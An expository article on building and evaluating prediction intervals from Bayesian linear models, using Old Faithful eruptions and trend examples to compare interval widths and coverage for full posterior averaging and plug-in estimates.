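# Prediction intervals from Bayesian linear models: how they are built, how often they hold, and what ignoring parameter uncertainty costs

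## What a 95% prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range, computed from past data, that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. This probability is called the nominal level and is often set at 95% by convention. National weather centres issue prediction intervals for temperature and rainfall, and epidemiologists issued them for COVID-19, as Allen, Burnello and Ziegel note in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025). One of the simplest ways to produce them is a Bayesian linear model, which forecasts the outcome as a weighted sum of predictors and treats the weights as uncertain. Nominal 95% intervals often contain the outcome less than 95% of the time. Statisticians disagree about how to build the interval and what it would mean for one to be right.

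### A forecast for Old Faithful

Rangers at Yellowstone National Park post a predicted time for the next eruption of the geyser Old Faithful, and they work it out from the length of the last one. A long eruption discharges more water and heat, so the geyser needs longer to recharge. Penn State's *Lesson 8*, part of an online statistics course, fits a straight line to 107 eruptions:

wait = 33.8 + 10.7 × duration, with both in minutes.

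The line predicts a wait of 85.4 minutes after a 4.8-minute eruption. The data are from the first eight days of August 1978. Rangers timed the eruptions with a stopwatch, according to McGill University's *Predicting the interval to eruption of Old Faithful Geyser*.

The general form of the model is y = xᵀβ + noise, where y is the outcome, x is the list of predictors (for the geyser, a constant and the duration), and the coefficients β are the weights on those predictors. The noise is the part of the wait that the duration does not explain, and its variance is σ². The usual assumption is that the noise is normally distributed with the same variance in every case. For the geyser, its estimated standard deviation is about 6.7 minutes.

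The true coefficients and noise variance are unknown, so a Bayesian starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of their values is before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the combinations that make the observed waits likely, giving the posterior distribution. To forecast the next wait, the Bayesian averages the forecasts from all the combinations, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average is the predictive distribution.

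The course notes *Prediction and Bayesian inference* carry out these steps by simulation on a smaller problem, predicting the incumbent party's vote share from economic growth alone, with data from 16 US presidential elections. The software draws 4,000 settings of intercept, slope and noise from the posterior. For growth of 2%, the expected vote is 49.9% under one setting and 54.9% under another. The software then adds a random error to each expected vote, scaled to that setting's noise. The 4,000 results are a sample from the predictive distribution. Their median is 52.4%, and 72% of them are above half the vote. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% would leave a 95% prediction interval.

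The choice of prior hardly mattered in that example, since the slope was 3.0 under the software's default prior and 3.1 under a uniform one. In the linear model, the standard flat prior, uniform in β and in log σ, gives the same ranges as the classical textbook method, so Penn State's figures for the geyser apply to both approaches.

### Three ranges and a shortcut

The same regression gives three ranges. The slope, 10.7, has a standard error of 0.63, which gives a 95% range of 9.5 to 12.0 extra minutes of waiting per extra minute of eruption. For the *mean* wait after eruptions of 4.8 minutes, the range is 83.3 to 87.5 minutes. For the *next* wait after one such eruption, it is 72.0 to 98.8 minutes. A Bayesian calls the ranges for the slope and the mean credible intervals. Only the range for the next wait is a prediction interval, and it is more than six times as wide as the range for the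 mean.

With a long enough record, we can estimate the slope and the mean wait as precisely as we like, but a single wait still varies by the noise, so the range for the next wait stays wider than the range for the mean. If a visitor used the range for the mean to forecast the next eruption, the geyser would go off inside it only about a quarter of the time. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report three randomized experiments on how people read scientific findings. They found that when scientists stress the precision of an estimate over the spread of individual outcomes, readers, including experts, can confuse the two and come away with sizable misperceptions.

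A forecaster can approximate the third range by treating the estimates 33.8, 10.7 and 6.7 as the true values and going 1.96 standard deviations of noise to either side of the line. This plug-in interval, here 72.3 to 98.5 minutes, is about a third of a minute shorter at each end than the full interval because it leaves out parameter uncertainty, the uncertainty about the coefficients and the noise variance. The omission makes little difference with 107 cases and one predictor, but it matters more when the cases are few, the predictors are many or the forecast point is far from the data. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, described formulas conditional on a best-fitting model as the most common method for computing prediction intervals.

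### Coverage, and over what

Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the outcome. The term is ambiguous unless we specify which cases, and much of the disagreement about Bayesian intervals comes from people calculating coverage over different sets of cases.

A frequentist measures how often the interval contains the new outcome over repeated samples, with the coefficients fixed. Suppose the true slope is 10.7, and we repeatedly simulate 107 eruptions plus one extra, compute an interval from the 107, and check whether it contains the extra eruption's wait. Both the interval and the wait change each time. The share of intervals that contain the wait is the procedure's coverage at that slope, and the frequentist wants it to be 95% at every slope. The chance for a single interval can differ from 95%. Given the 107 eruptions that produced the interval from 72.0 to 98.8, the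 true chance that it contains the extra wait might be 93% or 97%, depending on how typical those eruptions were.

Alternatively, each round can begin by drawing new coefficients from the prior. A Bayesian 95% interval then has 95% coverage by construction, provided the forecaster's prior and model are the ones used for the draws. This coverage is an average over the prior, so it can be 99% at some slopes and 90% at others. The method also requires a prior that can be sampled, which rules out a flat prior because it spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range.

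Users of forecasts mostly care about a third count, the share of hits over a run of real forecasts. According to the National Park Service's *Old Faithful Geyser* page, about 90% of the rangers' predictions are right to within 10 minutes either way. That figure is meaningful even if no model is true, but no theorem guarantees that next year's figure will match it. Short runs are also noisy. If a method's true coverage is 95%, the share of hits in 100 independent forecasts has a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

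### Right on average, wrong for a group

Prediction intervals can cover 95% of cases overall but a smaller share of a group that could be identified in advance. In the geyser example, suppose that waits scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 4 minutes after short eruptions and 8 minutes after long ones, and that the two kinds are equally common (these numbers are invented). A forecaster who overlooks this difference and always uses an interval of ±13.4 minutes will catch nearly every wait after a short eruption but only about 91% of those after a long one. Overall coverage is still 95%, but that is the wrong probability for a visitor who arrives just after a long eruption, even though the information needed to correct it was available.

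The overall coverage also depends on the mix of short and long eruptions. If nine eruptions in ten were long, the same intervals would cover 91 or 92% of the waits, even though neither kind of eruption had changed. Such a shift is plausible, since the park's brochure *Old Faithful Geyser* (2010) describes two eruptive modes, short and long, whose balance shifted after a local earthquake in 1998.

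In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) complained that most of the literature tested only overall coverage and assumed constant noise even where that was clearly false. He proposed tests of conditional coverage, meaning coverage given what the forecaster knew at the time. In practice, analysts group forecasts by period, region or interval width and check coverage within each group. Allen and colleagues define a stricter standard: of all the times a forecaster issues the same interval, 2.5% of outcomes should fall below it and 2.5% above it. They concede that few forecasters issue the same interval often enough to check this directly, and they propose a slightly weaker version that can be tested on data.

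### Calibration and width

Calibration is the broader idea behind coverage. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events it gives probability *p* happen with relative frequency *p*. Measuring the coverage of a 95% interval checks this at only one level; a full check would also include the 50% and 80% intervals.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make a forecast useful. Old Faithful erupts in practically any two-hour window. GeyserTimes' *Predicting Geysers* points out that a forecaster can therefore name such a window weeks ahead and be right more than 99% of the time, but this doesn't help visitors. Five-minute windows would be useful, but they miss more than half the eruptions.

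Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery make the same point with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007). Each day has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the day's outcome scatters around that mean with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the day's mean and can issue a 95% interval 3.9 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues the same interval every day, 5.5 units wide. Both have 95% long-run coverage, and over 10,000 simulated days they looked equally well calibrated on the standard graphical check. Yet on days when the mean is 2, the climatological interval contains the outcome only 78% of the time. Gneiting and his co-authors concluded that forecasters should aim for the narrowest predictive distributions that are still calibrated.

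The interval score combines both aims in one number, and lower is better. It equals the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which it misses. At the 95% level α is 0.05, so each minute outside the interval adds 40 to the score. The two-hour window for Old Faithful scores 120 whenever it contains the eruption. The regression interval scores 26.8 when it contains the eruption and 106.8 when the geyser erupts two minutes after the interval ends. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 6.7 minutes, the regression interval's average score is about 31.

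### Where the uncertainty comes from

Rob Hyndman, a statistician who writes the blog Hyndsight, lists at least four sources of uncertainty in a forecast from a time series in his post *Prediction intervals too narrow*:

1. the random error in the outcome itself;
2. the estimates of the parameters;
3. the choice of model for the past data;
4. whether the process behind the past data will continue.

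He writes that the usual time-series intervals account only for the random error. In one family of models, nominal 95% intervals covered as little as 71% of outcomes, which he attributes to the missing sources of uncertainty. The textbook Bayesian interval accounts for the random error and the uncertainty in the parameter estimates, since it averages over both the coefficients and the noise variance. It leaves out the other two sources. Its probabilities are conditional on the model, which for the geyser is a straight line with duration as the only predictor and noise of constant size.

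The geyser's later history shows how much the fourth source can matter. According to the National Park Service's *Old Faithful* page, the median wait had reached 102 minutes by January 2025. Eruptions seldom last more than 5 minutes, and after a 5-minute eruption the 1978 regression gives an interval that ends at about 101 minutes. At least half of today's waits would therefore fall outside their intervals. Averaging over the coefficients does not fix this, because the 1978 data left little doubt about their values in 1978.

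In regression, the predictors may themselves be forecasts, a difficulty that is not on Hyndman's list. The rangers know the length of the last eruption by the time they need it, but election forecasters have to estimate economic growth in the election year. In the election example, letting growth vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points increased the spread of the predicted vote only slightly, from 4.09 to 4.16 points, but someone forecasting several years ahead may know far less about the predictors. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warns that regression intervals are especially prone to be too narrow.

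### Four views

Statisticians disagree about how to build and judge the interval. Some hold that a forecaster should average over all plausible coefficients, because uncertainty about the coefficients is part of the uncertainty about the outcome. Others plug in the best estimates and accept an interval that is slightly too narrow, arguing that with enough data the loss is small compared with other errors. Some Bayesians build the interval by averaging but trust it only after it has shown the right coverage in repeated use. Other forecasters take the width from the errors of past forecasts instead of from the model.

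## The case for averaging over all plausible coefficients

*Bayesian inference and prediction*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, introduces averaging with a card puzzle. A hat holds three cards: one white on both sides, one black on both sides, and one with a side of each colour. A player draws a card at random, lays it on the table, sees black, and has to work out the probability that the underside is white. The all-black card was twice as likely as the mixed card to show black, so its probability is now 2/3 and the mixed card's is 1/3. Only the mixed card has a white underside, so the answer is 1/3. A player who assumed the card was certainly the all-black one, because it is the most probable, would give white a probability of zero and be wrong in a third of the rounds that show black.

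In regression, the unknown coefficients and noise variance take the place of the unknown card, and the predictive distribution is the same kind of weighted average:

p(y | data) = ∫ p(y | β, σ²) p(β, σ² | data) dβ dσ²

For most models, this integral has no exact solution. The linear model with normal noise is an exception, and its solution is short enough to follow line by line.

### The interval when the noise variance is known

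Suppose for now that σ² is known and only the coefficients are uncertain. Let X be the table of past predictors, with one row per case, and let **y** be the column of past outcomes. The prior for the coefficients is normal with mean m₀ and covariance matrix S₀.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed outcomes. Both are normal, so each is the exponential of a quadratic expression in β, and multiplying them adds the expressions. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product is −½ times

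(**y** − Xβ)ᵀ(**y** − Xβ)/σ² + (β − m₀)ᵀS₀⁻¹(β − m₀).

This sum is again quadratic in β, so the posterior is normal too. To find its mean m and covariance S, we expand the brackets and compare terms with the expansion of (β − m)ᵀS⁻¹(β − m). The terms with β on both sides give the covariance, and the terms with a single β give the mean:

S⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²

m = S(S₀⁻¹m₀ + Xᵀ**y**/σ²)

The inverse of a covariance matrix is called a precision matrix. The first line adds the precision of the prior to the precision of the data, and each new case adds a little more. The second line makes m a weighted average of the prior mean and the least-squares estimate β̂, the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors on the past data. Christen (2024) works through the same algebra in small steps in *Bayesian Linear Models*, and points out that a suitable prior can give a unique estimate when some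 predictors duplicate each other, which least squares alone cannot do.

The forecast itself needs no further integration. The next outcome is y = xᵀβ + noise. Under the posterior, xᵀβ is normal with mean xᵀm and variance xᵀSx. The new noise is independent of everything in the past data, so its variance simply adds. The predictive distribution is therefore normal with mean xᵀm and variance

σ² + xᵀSx,

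and the 95% prediction interval runs 1.96 standard deviations either side of xᵀm.

The term σ² is the noise in a single outcome, and xᵀSx is the forecaster's uncertainty about the height of the line at x. This uncertainty shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate and grows as x moves away from the cases she has. A credible interval for the mean outcome uses only xᵀSx, and a plug-in interval uses only σ².

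The simple sum holds only when the noise is independent. If this year's error tends to resemble last year's, the latest errors help predict the next one, and both the mean and the variance need extra terms, which Christen provides.

### Why the covariances matter

The matrix S has the variance of each coefficient on its diagonal and the covariances between coefficients elsewhere. A regression table usually shows only the standard errors, which are the square roots of the diagonal entries, so a forecast whose uncertainty is based on them alone leaves out the covariances.

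Suppose we fit a straight-line trend, y = a + bt + noise, to ten yearly observations, t = 1 to 10, with a prior so wide that it has almost no influence. S then equals σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. In units of σ², the variance of the intercept a is 0.467, the variance of the slope b is 0.0121, and their covariance is −0.0667. The covariance is negative because every plausible line has to pass close to the middle of the data, so a steeper line must start lower.

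For a forecast of year 15, xᵀSx has three parts:

- the intercept's variance, 0.467;
- the slope's variance times 15², which is 2.727;
- the covariance times 2 × 15, which is −2.000.

They add up to 1.194, so the 95% interval extends 2.90σ on either side of the central forecast. Without the covariance, the sum would be 3.194 and the interval would extend 4.01σ on either side, which is more than a third too wide.

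Leaving out the covariance can also make the interval too narrow. Suppose someone uses the same line to estimate the outcome in year −4, five years before the record starts. By symmetry, the correct half-width is again 2.90σ. The covariance term is now positive, so omitting it reduces the half-width to 2.53σ. A forecaster who simulates the intercept and the slope separately, each from its own standard error, makes this mistake.

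### What a prior contributes

An informative prior can narrow the interval. Suppose the forecaster believes, before seeing the ten observations, that the yearly change is probably close to zero, and expresses this as a normal prior for the slope with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1σ. The data alone would give the slope a standard deviation of 0.11σ, so the prior gets 55% of the weight and the data 45%. The half-width for year 15 falls from 2.90σ to 2.48σ.

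The prior also moves the centre of the interval. If the least-squares slope is 0.3σ a year, the posterior mean slope is only 0.14σ a year, and the forecast for year 15 drops by about 1.6σ. This shift improves the forecast if the prior belief was well founded, but otherwise it leaves the narrower interval less accurately centred.

Economists have had strong reasons to accept this risk. Zellner (1985), in *Bayesian Econometrics*, considers a model that forecasts six economic variables from ten quarterly lags of each. Each equation has 60 lag coefficients, and twenty years of data provide only 80 quarters to estimate them from. He reports that unrestricted models of this type gave imprecise forecasts, worse than those of much simpler models. When Robert Litterman added a prior that effectively reduced the number of free coefficients, the forecasts compared very favourably with the alternatives.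 Zellner also argues that non-Bayesians use a great deal of prior information too, but informally, for example when they decide which variables to leave out of an equation.

### The interval when the noise variance is unknown

In practice the forecaster has to estimate σ² from the same data. The usual estimate, s², is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p, where n is the number of observations and p the number of coefficients. With ten observations and two coefficients, s² has only eight degrees of freedom.

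Under the flat prior, the posterior for the coefficients given σ² is normal with mean β̂ and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. In the posterior for σ², (n − p)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. For the ten-point trend, σ lies between 0.68s and 1.92s with 95% probability, so the noise could well be almost twice as large as the residual estimate s but is unlikely to be much less than two thirds of it.

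The t distribution comes from combining these layers, as Tokdar, in *Prediction*, a set of lecture notes, proves in a few lines. For any given σ, the predictive variance is σ²(1 + h), where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x is the leverage of the forecast point. The forecast error divided by σ√(1 + h) is therefore a standard normal variable. The forecaster knows only s, so she has to divide by s√(1 + h) instead, which multiplies the standard normal by σ/s. That ratio is itself random, and it is one over the square root of a chi-square variable divided by its degrees of freedom. A standard normal multiplied by such a ratio is, by definition, a t variable with n − p degrees of freedom. The 95% prediction interval is

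xᵀβ̂ ± t(n−p) · s · √(1 + h),

where t(n−p) is the 97.5% point of that distribution. Over repeated samples it has exactly 95% coverage if the model is right.

The formula has two corrections to the plug-in interval xᵀβ̂ ± 1.96s. The multiplier t(n−p) replaces 1.96 because σ is uncertain, and the factor √(1 + h) allows for the uncertain coefficients. For a straight line, *Introduction to Bayesian Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, writes out the leverage as 1/n plus the squared distance of the forecast point from the average predictor, divided by the sum of the squared distances of all the past cases. For the ten-point trend this is

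h = 1/10 + (t − 5.5)²/82.5,

and the multiplier for eight degrees of freedom is 2.31.

| Forecast for | Leverage h | Half-width, averaging | Half-width, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| year 11 | 0.47 | 2.79s | 1.96s |
| year 15 | 1.19 | 3.42s | 1.96s |
| year 20 | 2.65 | 4.40s | 1.96s |

At year 15 the full interval is 74% wider than the plug-in interval. Accounting only for uncertainty in the noise variance would widen the plug-in interval by 18%, and accounting only for uncertainty in the coefficients would widen it by 48%. By year 20 the full interval is more than twice as wide as the plug-in interval, whose width is the same however far ahead the forecast is.

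More data reduce both corrections quickly. With twenty yearly observations instead of ten, the half-width five years past the end of the record is 2.46s. For Old Faithful, with 107 eruptions, the multiplier is 1.98 and the leverage at 4.8 minutes is about 0.025, which is why the plug-in interval was only a third of a minute narrower at each end. The textbook chapter's model predicts body fat from waist size, using data on 252 men. Even for the man with the largest waist, 148 cm against an average of 93, the leverage is only about 0.11, so uncertainty in the coefficients widens his interval by about 5%.

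Additional predictors have the opposite effect. The leverages of the cases used for fitting always add up to p, so their average is p/n. In an equation like Zellner's, with 60 lag coefficients and at most 80 quarters, the average leverage is at least 0.75 under a flat prior, even without extrapolating beyond the data.

### When there is no formula

The t interval works when the forecaster knows the predictors. But forecasters predict many economic and environmental series from the series' own past values, with a model such as yₜ = a + byₜ₋₁ + noise. Forecasting next year's value is an ordinary regression with this year's value as the predictor. Forecasting the year after requires next year's value, which is also a forecast. Substituting next year's equation into the following year's produces terms such as b² and b times next year's noise, so the predictive distribution is no longer a t.

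Liu, a statistician who worked on approximations to this problem, summarises earlier results. Broemeling and Land (1984) showed that the joint predictive distribution of the next k outcomes is a product of k t distributions, each conditional on the outcomes before it. To get the distribution of the k-th outcome alone, the forecaster must integrate over the earlier ones, which Liu describes as very difficult at longer horizons. Thompson and Miller (1986) proposed simulating that distribution instead.

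The recipe needs only a random number generator. The lecture notes by Banerjee, in *Bayesian Linear Model*, set out the draws for ordinary regression, and a series with lags needs one more step. With a flat prior, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a noise variance σ², by dividing (n − p)s² by a random chi-square number with n − p degrees of freedom.
2. Draw coefficients β from a normal distribution with mean β̂ and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, using the σ² just drawn.
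3. Draw next year's noise with variance σ² and add it to the model's prediction under β. The result is a simulated outcome for next year.
4. Feed this outcome back in as the lag for the following year, draw new noise, and continue to the last year needed, keeping β and σ² fixed along the way.
5. Repeat the whole procedure several thousand times. For each year, sort the simulated outcomes and read off the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

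With 4,000 repetitions, each tail contains 100 simulated outcomes. The probability cut off at each end has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, so the simulation error is small. A forecaster can test the code on the ten-point trend, where the interval for year 15 should reach about 3.42s on either side of its center.

Averaging can change the centre of such a forecast as well as its width. Suppose a series stands 10 units above a known base level, and the share b of the gap that persists from one year to the next is either 0.8 or 1.0, with equal posterior probability (the numbers are invented). After ten years the expected gap is about 1 unit if b is 0.8 and still 10 units if b is 1.0, so the average forecast is 5.5. Plugging in the posterior mean of b, 0.9, gives 3.5. The variance of the accumulated noise is 2.7σ² if b is 0.8 and 10σ² if b is 1.0, against 4.6σ² for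 the plug-in forecast. Averaging includes the possibility that the gap and the shocks never fade, which the plug-in forecast leaves out.

The same recipe can include uncertain predictors. Zellner complained that forecasters often guess the future values of the predictors and that these guesses strongly affect the intervals. A forecaster with a model for the predictors can instead draw their future values inside the loop, as the election forecast in the previous section did with economic growth.

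### Forecasts that go wrong together

Keeping β fixed within each simulated future matters because all the forecasts from one fit use the same estimated coefficients, so their errors are related even though the noise is independent from year to year. If the estimated slope of the ten-point trend is too steep, the forecasts for years 11, 12 and 13 will all tend to be too high, and by a growing amount.

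Banerjee gives the joint distribution of several forecasts. With a flat prior and a given σ², the forecast errors at points x₁ and x₂ have covariance σ²x₁ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₂. In the trend example, the correlation is 0.41 between the errors for years 11 and 15, and 0.63 between those for years 15 and 20. Both correlations would be zero under a plug-in forecast.

Averaging over plausible coefficients matters most for totals. Suppose a company wants a 95% interval for its total sales over years 11 to 15. The correct half-width is 11.4s. If an analyst computes the five yearly variances correctly but adds them as if the errors were independent, she gets 6.9s. Redrawing the coefficients for every year in the simulation produces the same mistake, because errors in the slope then partly cancel across years. The plug-in half-width is only 4.4s, which is less than 40% of the correct one, compared with 57% for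 year 15 alone.

Forecasts are also harder to check when they share coefficients. If five forecasts from the same fit all miss, a single error in the slope may have caused every miss, so they are weaker evidence against the method than five misses from separate data sets. Five hits from the same fit are likewise weaker evidence for the method.

### The argument for averaging

Zellner's case for averaging starts from the fact that the forecaster doesn't know the parameters. The model supplies a distribution for the future outcome given the parameters, so she can't use that distribution directly. Averaging it over the posterior gives her one she can use.

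If a forecaster believes the model, and her beliefs about β and σ² match the posterior, then the rules of probability determine her probability for any range of outcomes. For the plug-in interval for year 15 of the trend, that probability is about 78%. If she nevertheless calls it a 95% interval, she should be willing to pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome falls inside, even though the ticket is worth about 78 cents according to her own beliefs. Statisticians call beliefs coherent when they are free of such contradictions. Zellner mentions two axiom systems, by Harold Jeffreys and Leonard Savage, that support the Bayesian approach on similar grounds, but he chose not to dwell on them because his audience of econometricians cared more about how well methods worked.

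Tokdar similarly objects that a forecaster who uses the plug-in treats a single estimate as if it captured everything she knows about the parameter. This amounts to having a posterior with all its probability at one point, which ten observations cannot justify.

Seymour Geisser, a statistician at the University of Minnesota, went further and argued that statisticians should stop making parameters the goal of their work. *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (Geisser, 1975) opens by saying that the field had put its emphasis in the wrong place. Some unknowns, such as the speed of light, are measurable physical quantities, but he thought most regression coefficients are artificial constructs that statisticians introduce for convenience and then make precise claims about. Such claims are safe to make because nobody will ever observe the coefficients. A forecast is riskier because a client can hold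 back part of the data and check the forecast against it. Geisser called the predictive distribution "the ultimate in statistical prediction" and regarded point forecasts and similar results as summaries of it. According to Christensen and Johnson (2008), who wrote about his career, he wanted to judge a statistical model by the quality of its predictions.

Geisser's position is in some tension with the coherence argument, because if the coefficients don't exist, it is odd to insist on being uncertain about their true values. Geisser would answer that the coefficients are a device for getting from past outcomes to future ones, and that only the resulting distribution needs to make sense. Doan, Litterman and Sims described economic forecasting similarly. They started from a joint prior for the observed and future values of the series, then conditioned on the observed values to get a distribution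 for the future ones.

Aitchison and Dunsmore (1975) connect the predictive distribution to decisions in "Decisive prediction", the third chapter of *Statistical Prediction Analysis*. They treat the future outcome as the unknown state of the world. The decision-maker uses the predictive distribution to judge how plausible each outcome is, then chooses the action with the best average consequences. For example, a supplier who loses 19 times as much from a missing unit as from an unsold one should stock up to the 95% point of the predictive distribution. If demand follows the ten-point trend, that point lies 2.75s above the central forecast for year 15. The plug-in distribution puts it at 1.64s, so a supplier who relied on it would run out far more often than intended.

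One argument for averaging doesn't depend on accepting Bayesian beliefs. The statistician Hisataka Kuboki warns that plugging in can seriously understate the spread of future outcomes, and reports a result by Aitchison (1975). Aitchison compared forecast distributions by their shortfall, which is the expected difference, over repeated samples, between the logarithm of the true probability density at the outcome and the logarithm of the forecast density. In many standard models, the Bayesian predictive distribution with a vague prior has a smaller shortfall than the plug-in for every value of the parameters. In the ten-point trend, the shortfall for year 15 is 0.46 with averaging and 0.90 with the plug-in, whatever the true slope and noise. These figures hold only if the outcomes follow a straight line with normal noise.

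### How far the argument reaches

The rule that a forecaster must average over every unknown has no natural stopping point if taken literally. A Bayesian who argues for the t interval over the plug-in interval because the coefficients are unknown must also admit that the model is unknown.

A prior has settings of its own, such as the standard deviation of 0.1σ for the slope in the example above, and these are also uncertain. Geisser describes two ways to deal with this. The forecaster can put a further prior on the settings and average over them too, or she can estimate the settings from the data and insert the estimates, which gives what he calls an approximate predictive distribution. The second method is still a plug-in, applied to the prior's settings instead of the coefficients. It usually does less damage than plugging in coefficients, because a change in the settings tends to affect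 the forecast less than an equal-sized change in the coefficients, but the coherence argument applies to it too.

Coherence also does not guarantee a well-centred interval. The forecaster who expected a slope near zero was coherent, but her interval could still be centred 1.6σ too low. Zellner judged Bayesian methods by how well they performed in applications, and he cited studies in which they did well. He conceded that fixing some parameters at their estimates may be satisfactory in large samples, but he objected to doing so in small and moderate samples, where he considered the approximation poor.

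## The case for plugging in the best estimates

Zellner accepted treating parameters as fixed in large samples. Many working forecasters go further, arguing that uncertainty in the coefficients is too small to matter even at ordinary sample sizes. Calculations support this for a single forecast close to the data.

### What the shortcut costs

Suppose that σ is known and only the coefficients are uncertain. The plug-in interval is xᵀβ̂ ± zσ, where z is 1.96 at the 95% level. The forecast error combines the new noise with the error in the estimated line. Over repeated samples it is normal with standard deviation σ√(1 + h), where h is the leverage of the forecast point. The interval contains the outcome whenever this error is smaller than zσ in size, so the coverage is

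2Φ(z/√(1 + h)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For small h, z/√(1 + h) is close to z − zh/2. The shortcut therefore cuts a strip of width zh/2 from each end of the area under the normal curve, at a point where the curve has height φ(z). The two strips together give

loss of coverage ≈ zφ(z)h,

or 0.115h at the 95% level.

Leverage h averages p/n over the data points. With five coefficients and 100 observations, a typical h is therefore 0.05, and coverage is about 94.4%. With only 20 observations, h averages 0.25 and coverage is about 92%. For Old Faithful after a 4.8-minute eruption, coverage is 94.7%.

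The loss is this small because the effects of an error in the line mostly cancel. If the line is too high, the interval misses more outcomes at the bottom but covers nearly as many extra ones at the top. The net loss is proportional to the square of the error. An error of 0.2σ lowers coverage by about half a percentage point, and an error of 0.1σ lowers it by about a tenth of a point. The average squared error, and therefore the average loss, shrinks like 1/n.

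*Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) gives the general version of this argument. It uses a Taylor series around the true parameters to show that, under regularity conditions, plug-in coverage differs from the nominal level by a constant divided by n, plus smaller terms. The constant depends on the bias and variance of the estimates. The paper also mentions special cases in which plug-in coverage stays away from the nominal level however large the sample.

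The plug-in interval does even better on the interval score, which changes slowly when the width is nearly right. Its expected score is about 0.1% worse than that of the full interval at h = 0.05 and about 2.4% worse at h = 0.25. The shortcut is less attractive to someone who is penalized for each miss, because at h = 0.05 the share of misses rises from 5% to 5.6%, which is a ninth more, and for a 99% interval it rises by almost a fifth.

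A forecaster who must also estimate σ but still uses 1.96 loses a little more coverage, ending up at 94.1% with five coefficients and 100 observations. Chatfield remarks that replacing the normal multiplier with the t multiplier makes little difference except in series of fewer than about 20 observations, where he expects other errors to be more serious. In Simon Fraser University's *STAT 804 Lecture 18 Notes*, Richard Lockhart adds that the t multiplier has no particular justification when the noise isn't normal. Most of the forecast error is noise, so coverage can then be far from nominal with either multiplier.

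### Chatfield's ranking of the errors

In a 1998 chapter, Chris Chatfield, a statistician at the University of Bath, judged it "usually adequate" to substitute estimates into the variance formulas for time series. He argued that the effect on coverage is of order 1/n and probably smaller than the effects of a wrong model or of outliers and errors in the data. He thought the major failures generally came from sudden changes in the underlying process, when no method of computing intervals is likely to work.

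He made an exception for series shorter than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many parameters and the forecast reaches far ahead.

An example shows why he ranked the errors this way. Suppose that, in the model with five coefficients and 100 observations, the standard deviation of the noise is 10% larger in the forecast period than in the past. A 95% interval that averages over the coefficients then covers 92.6% of outcomes, and the plug-in interval covers 91.9%. The change in the noise lowers coverage by 2.4 points, and plugging in the estimates lowers it by only another 0.7.

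Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, compared two models of the same series to show the "overriding importance of careful model specification". One was a second-order autoregression, which predicts each value from the previous two and assumes that the series keeps returning to a fixed mean. The other predicted each change from the previous change, so that shocks never fade completely. Both fitted the past acceptably, but the second gave much wider intervals, and the difference in width was far larger than any correction for parameter uncertainty. The series then rose sharply, and Chatfield considered the wider intervals more realistic. The ten oil-price models he cites elsewhere also disagreed widely.

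A Bayesian can object that uncertainty about the coefficients explains part of this example. Written in levels instead of changes, the second model also predicts each value from the previous two, with coefficients that sum to exactly 1, so it is a special case of the first model apart from the constant term. A forecaster who averaged over all plausible coefficients of the autoregression, including those with a sum close to 1, would have recovered some of the missing width. How much of the total error counts as parameter error therefore depends on how broadly the forecaster defines the model.

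A simulation in freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) supports Chatfield's ranking. It generated 10,000 artificial series from an ARIMA model, which forecasts a series from its own past values and past shocks, usually after differencing. It then fitted a model to 90 observations from each series and forecast the next ten. When the software was given the correct number of lags and differences and estimated only the coefficients, the plug-in intervals' coverage was just under the nominal 80% and 95%. When the software also chose the lags and differences, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap grew with the horizon.

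Allowing for parameter uncertainty can help little when economic conditions change sharply. Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, fitted first-order autoregressions to annual GDP growth in the United Kingdom and Spain from 1962 to 2001, then forecast the next ten years with 90% intervals. Ten years ahead, the Bayesian interval with a flat prior was 8% wider than the plug-in interval for the UK and 15% wider for Spain. In 2009 growth fell below the intervals in both countries. The intervals would have needed a nominal level of 99.8% for the UK and 99.2% for Spain to include those outcomes. One or two misses in ten years are compatible with 90% coverage, so these misses don't discredit either method. But the fall in growth during the financial crisis was far larger than uncertainty about the coefficients could explain.

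### How the plug-in became the default

In ordinary regression the exact prediction interval has a short formula, so leaving out the correction for parameter uncertainty saves a forecaster almost no work. Plugging in the estimates became standard in time series, where an exact formula rarely exists.

Exponential smoothing is a good example. Each forecast is a weighted average of the latest observation, with weight a, and the previous forecast, with weight 1 − a. If σ² is the variance of the one-step errors, the variance k steps ahead is

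[1 + (k − 1)a²]σ².

With a = 0.3, this comes to 1.81σ² at ten steps. The calculation needs only two estimates, and Chatfield considers it reasonable if the one-step errors are uncorrelated and the data show no trend or other obvious pattern that the method leaves out.

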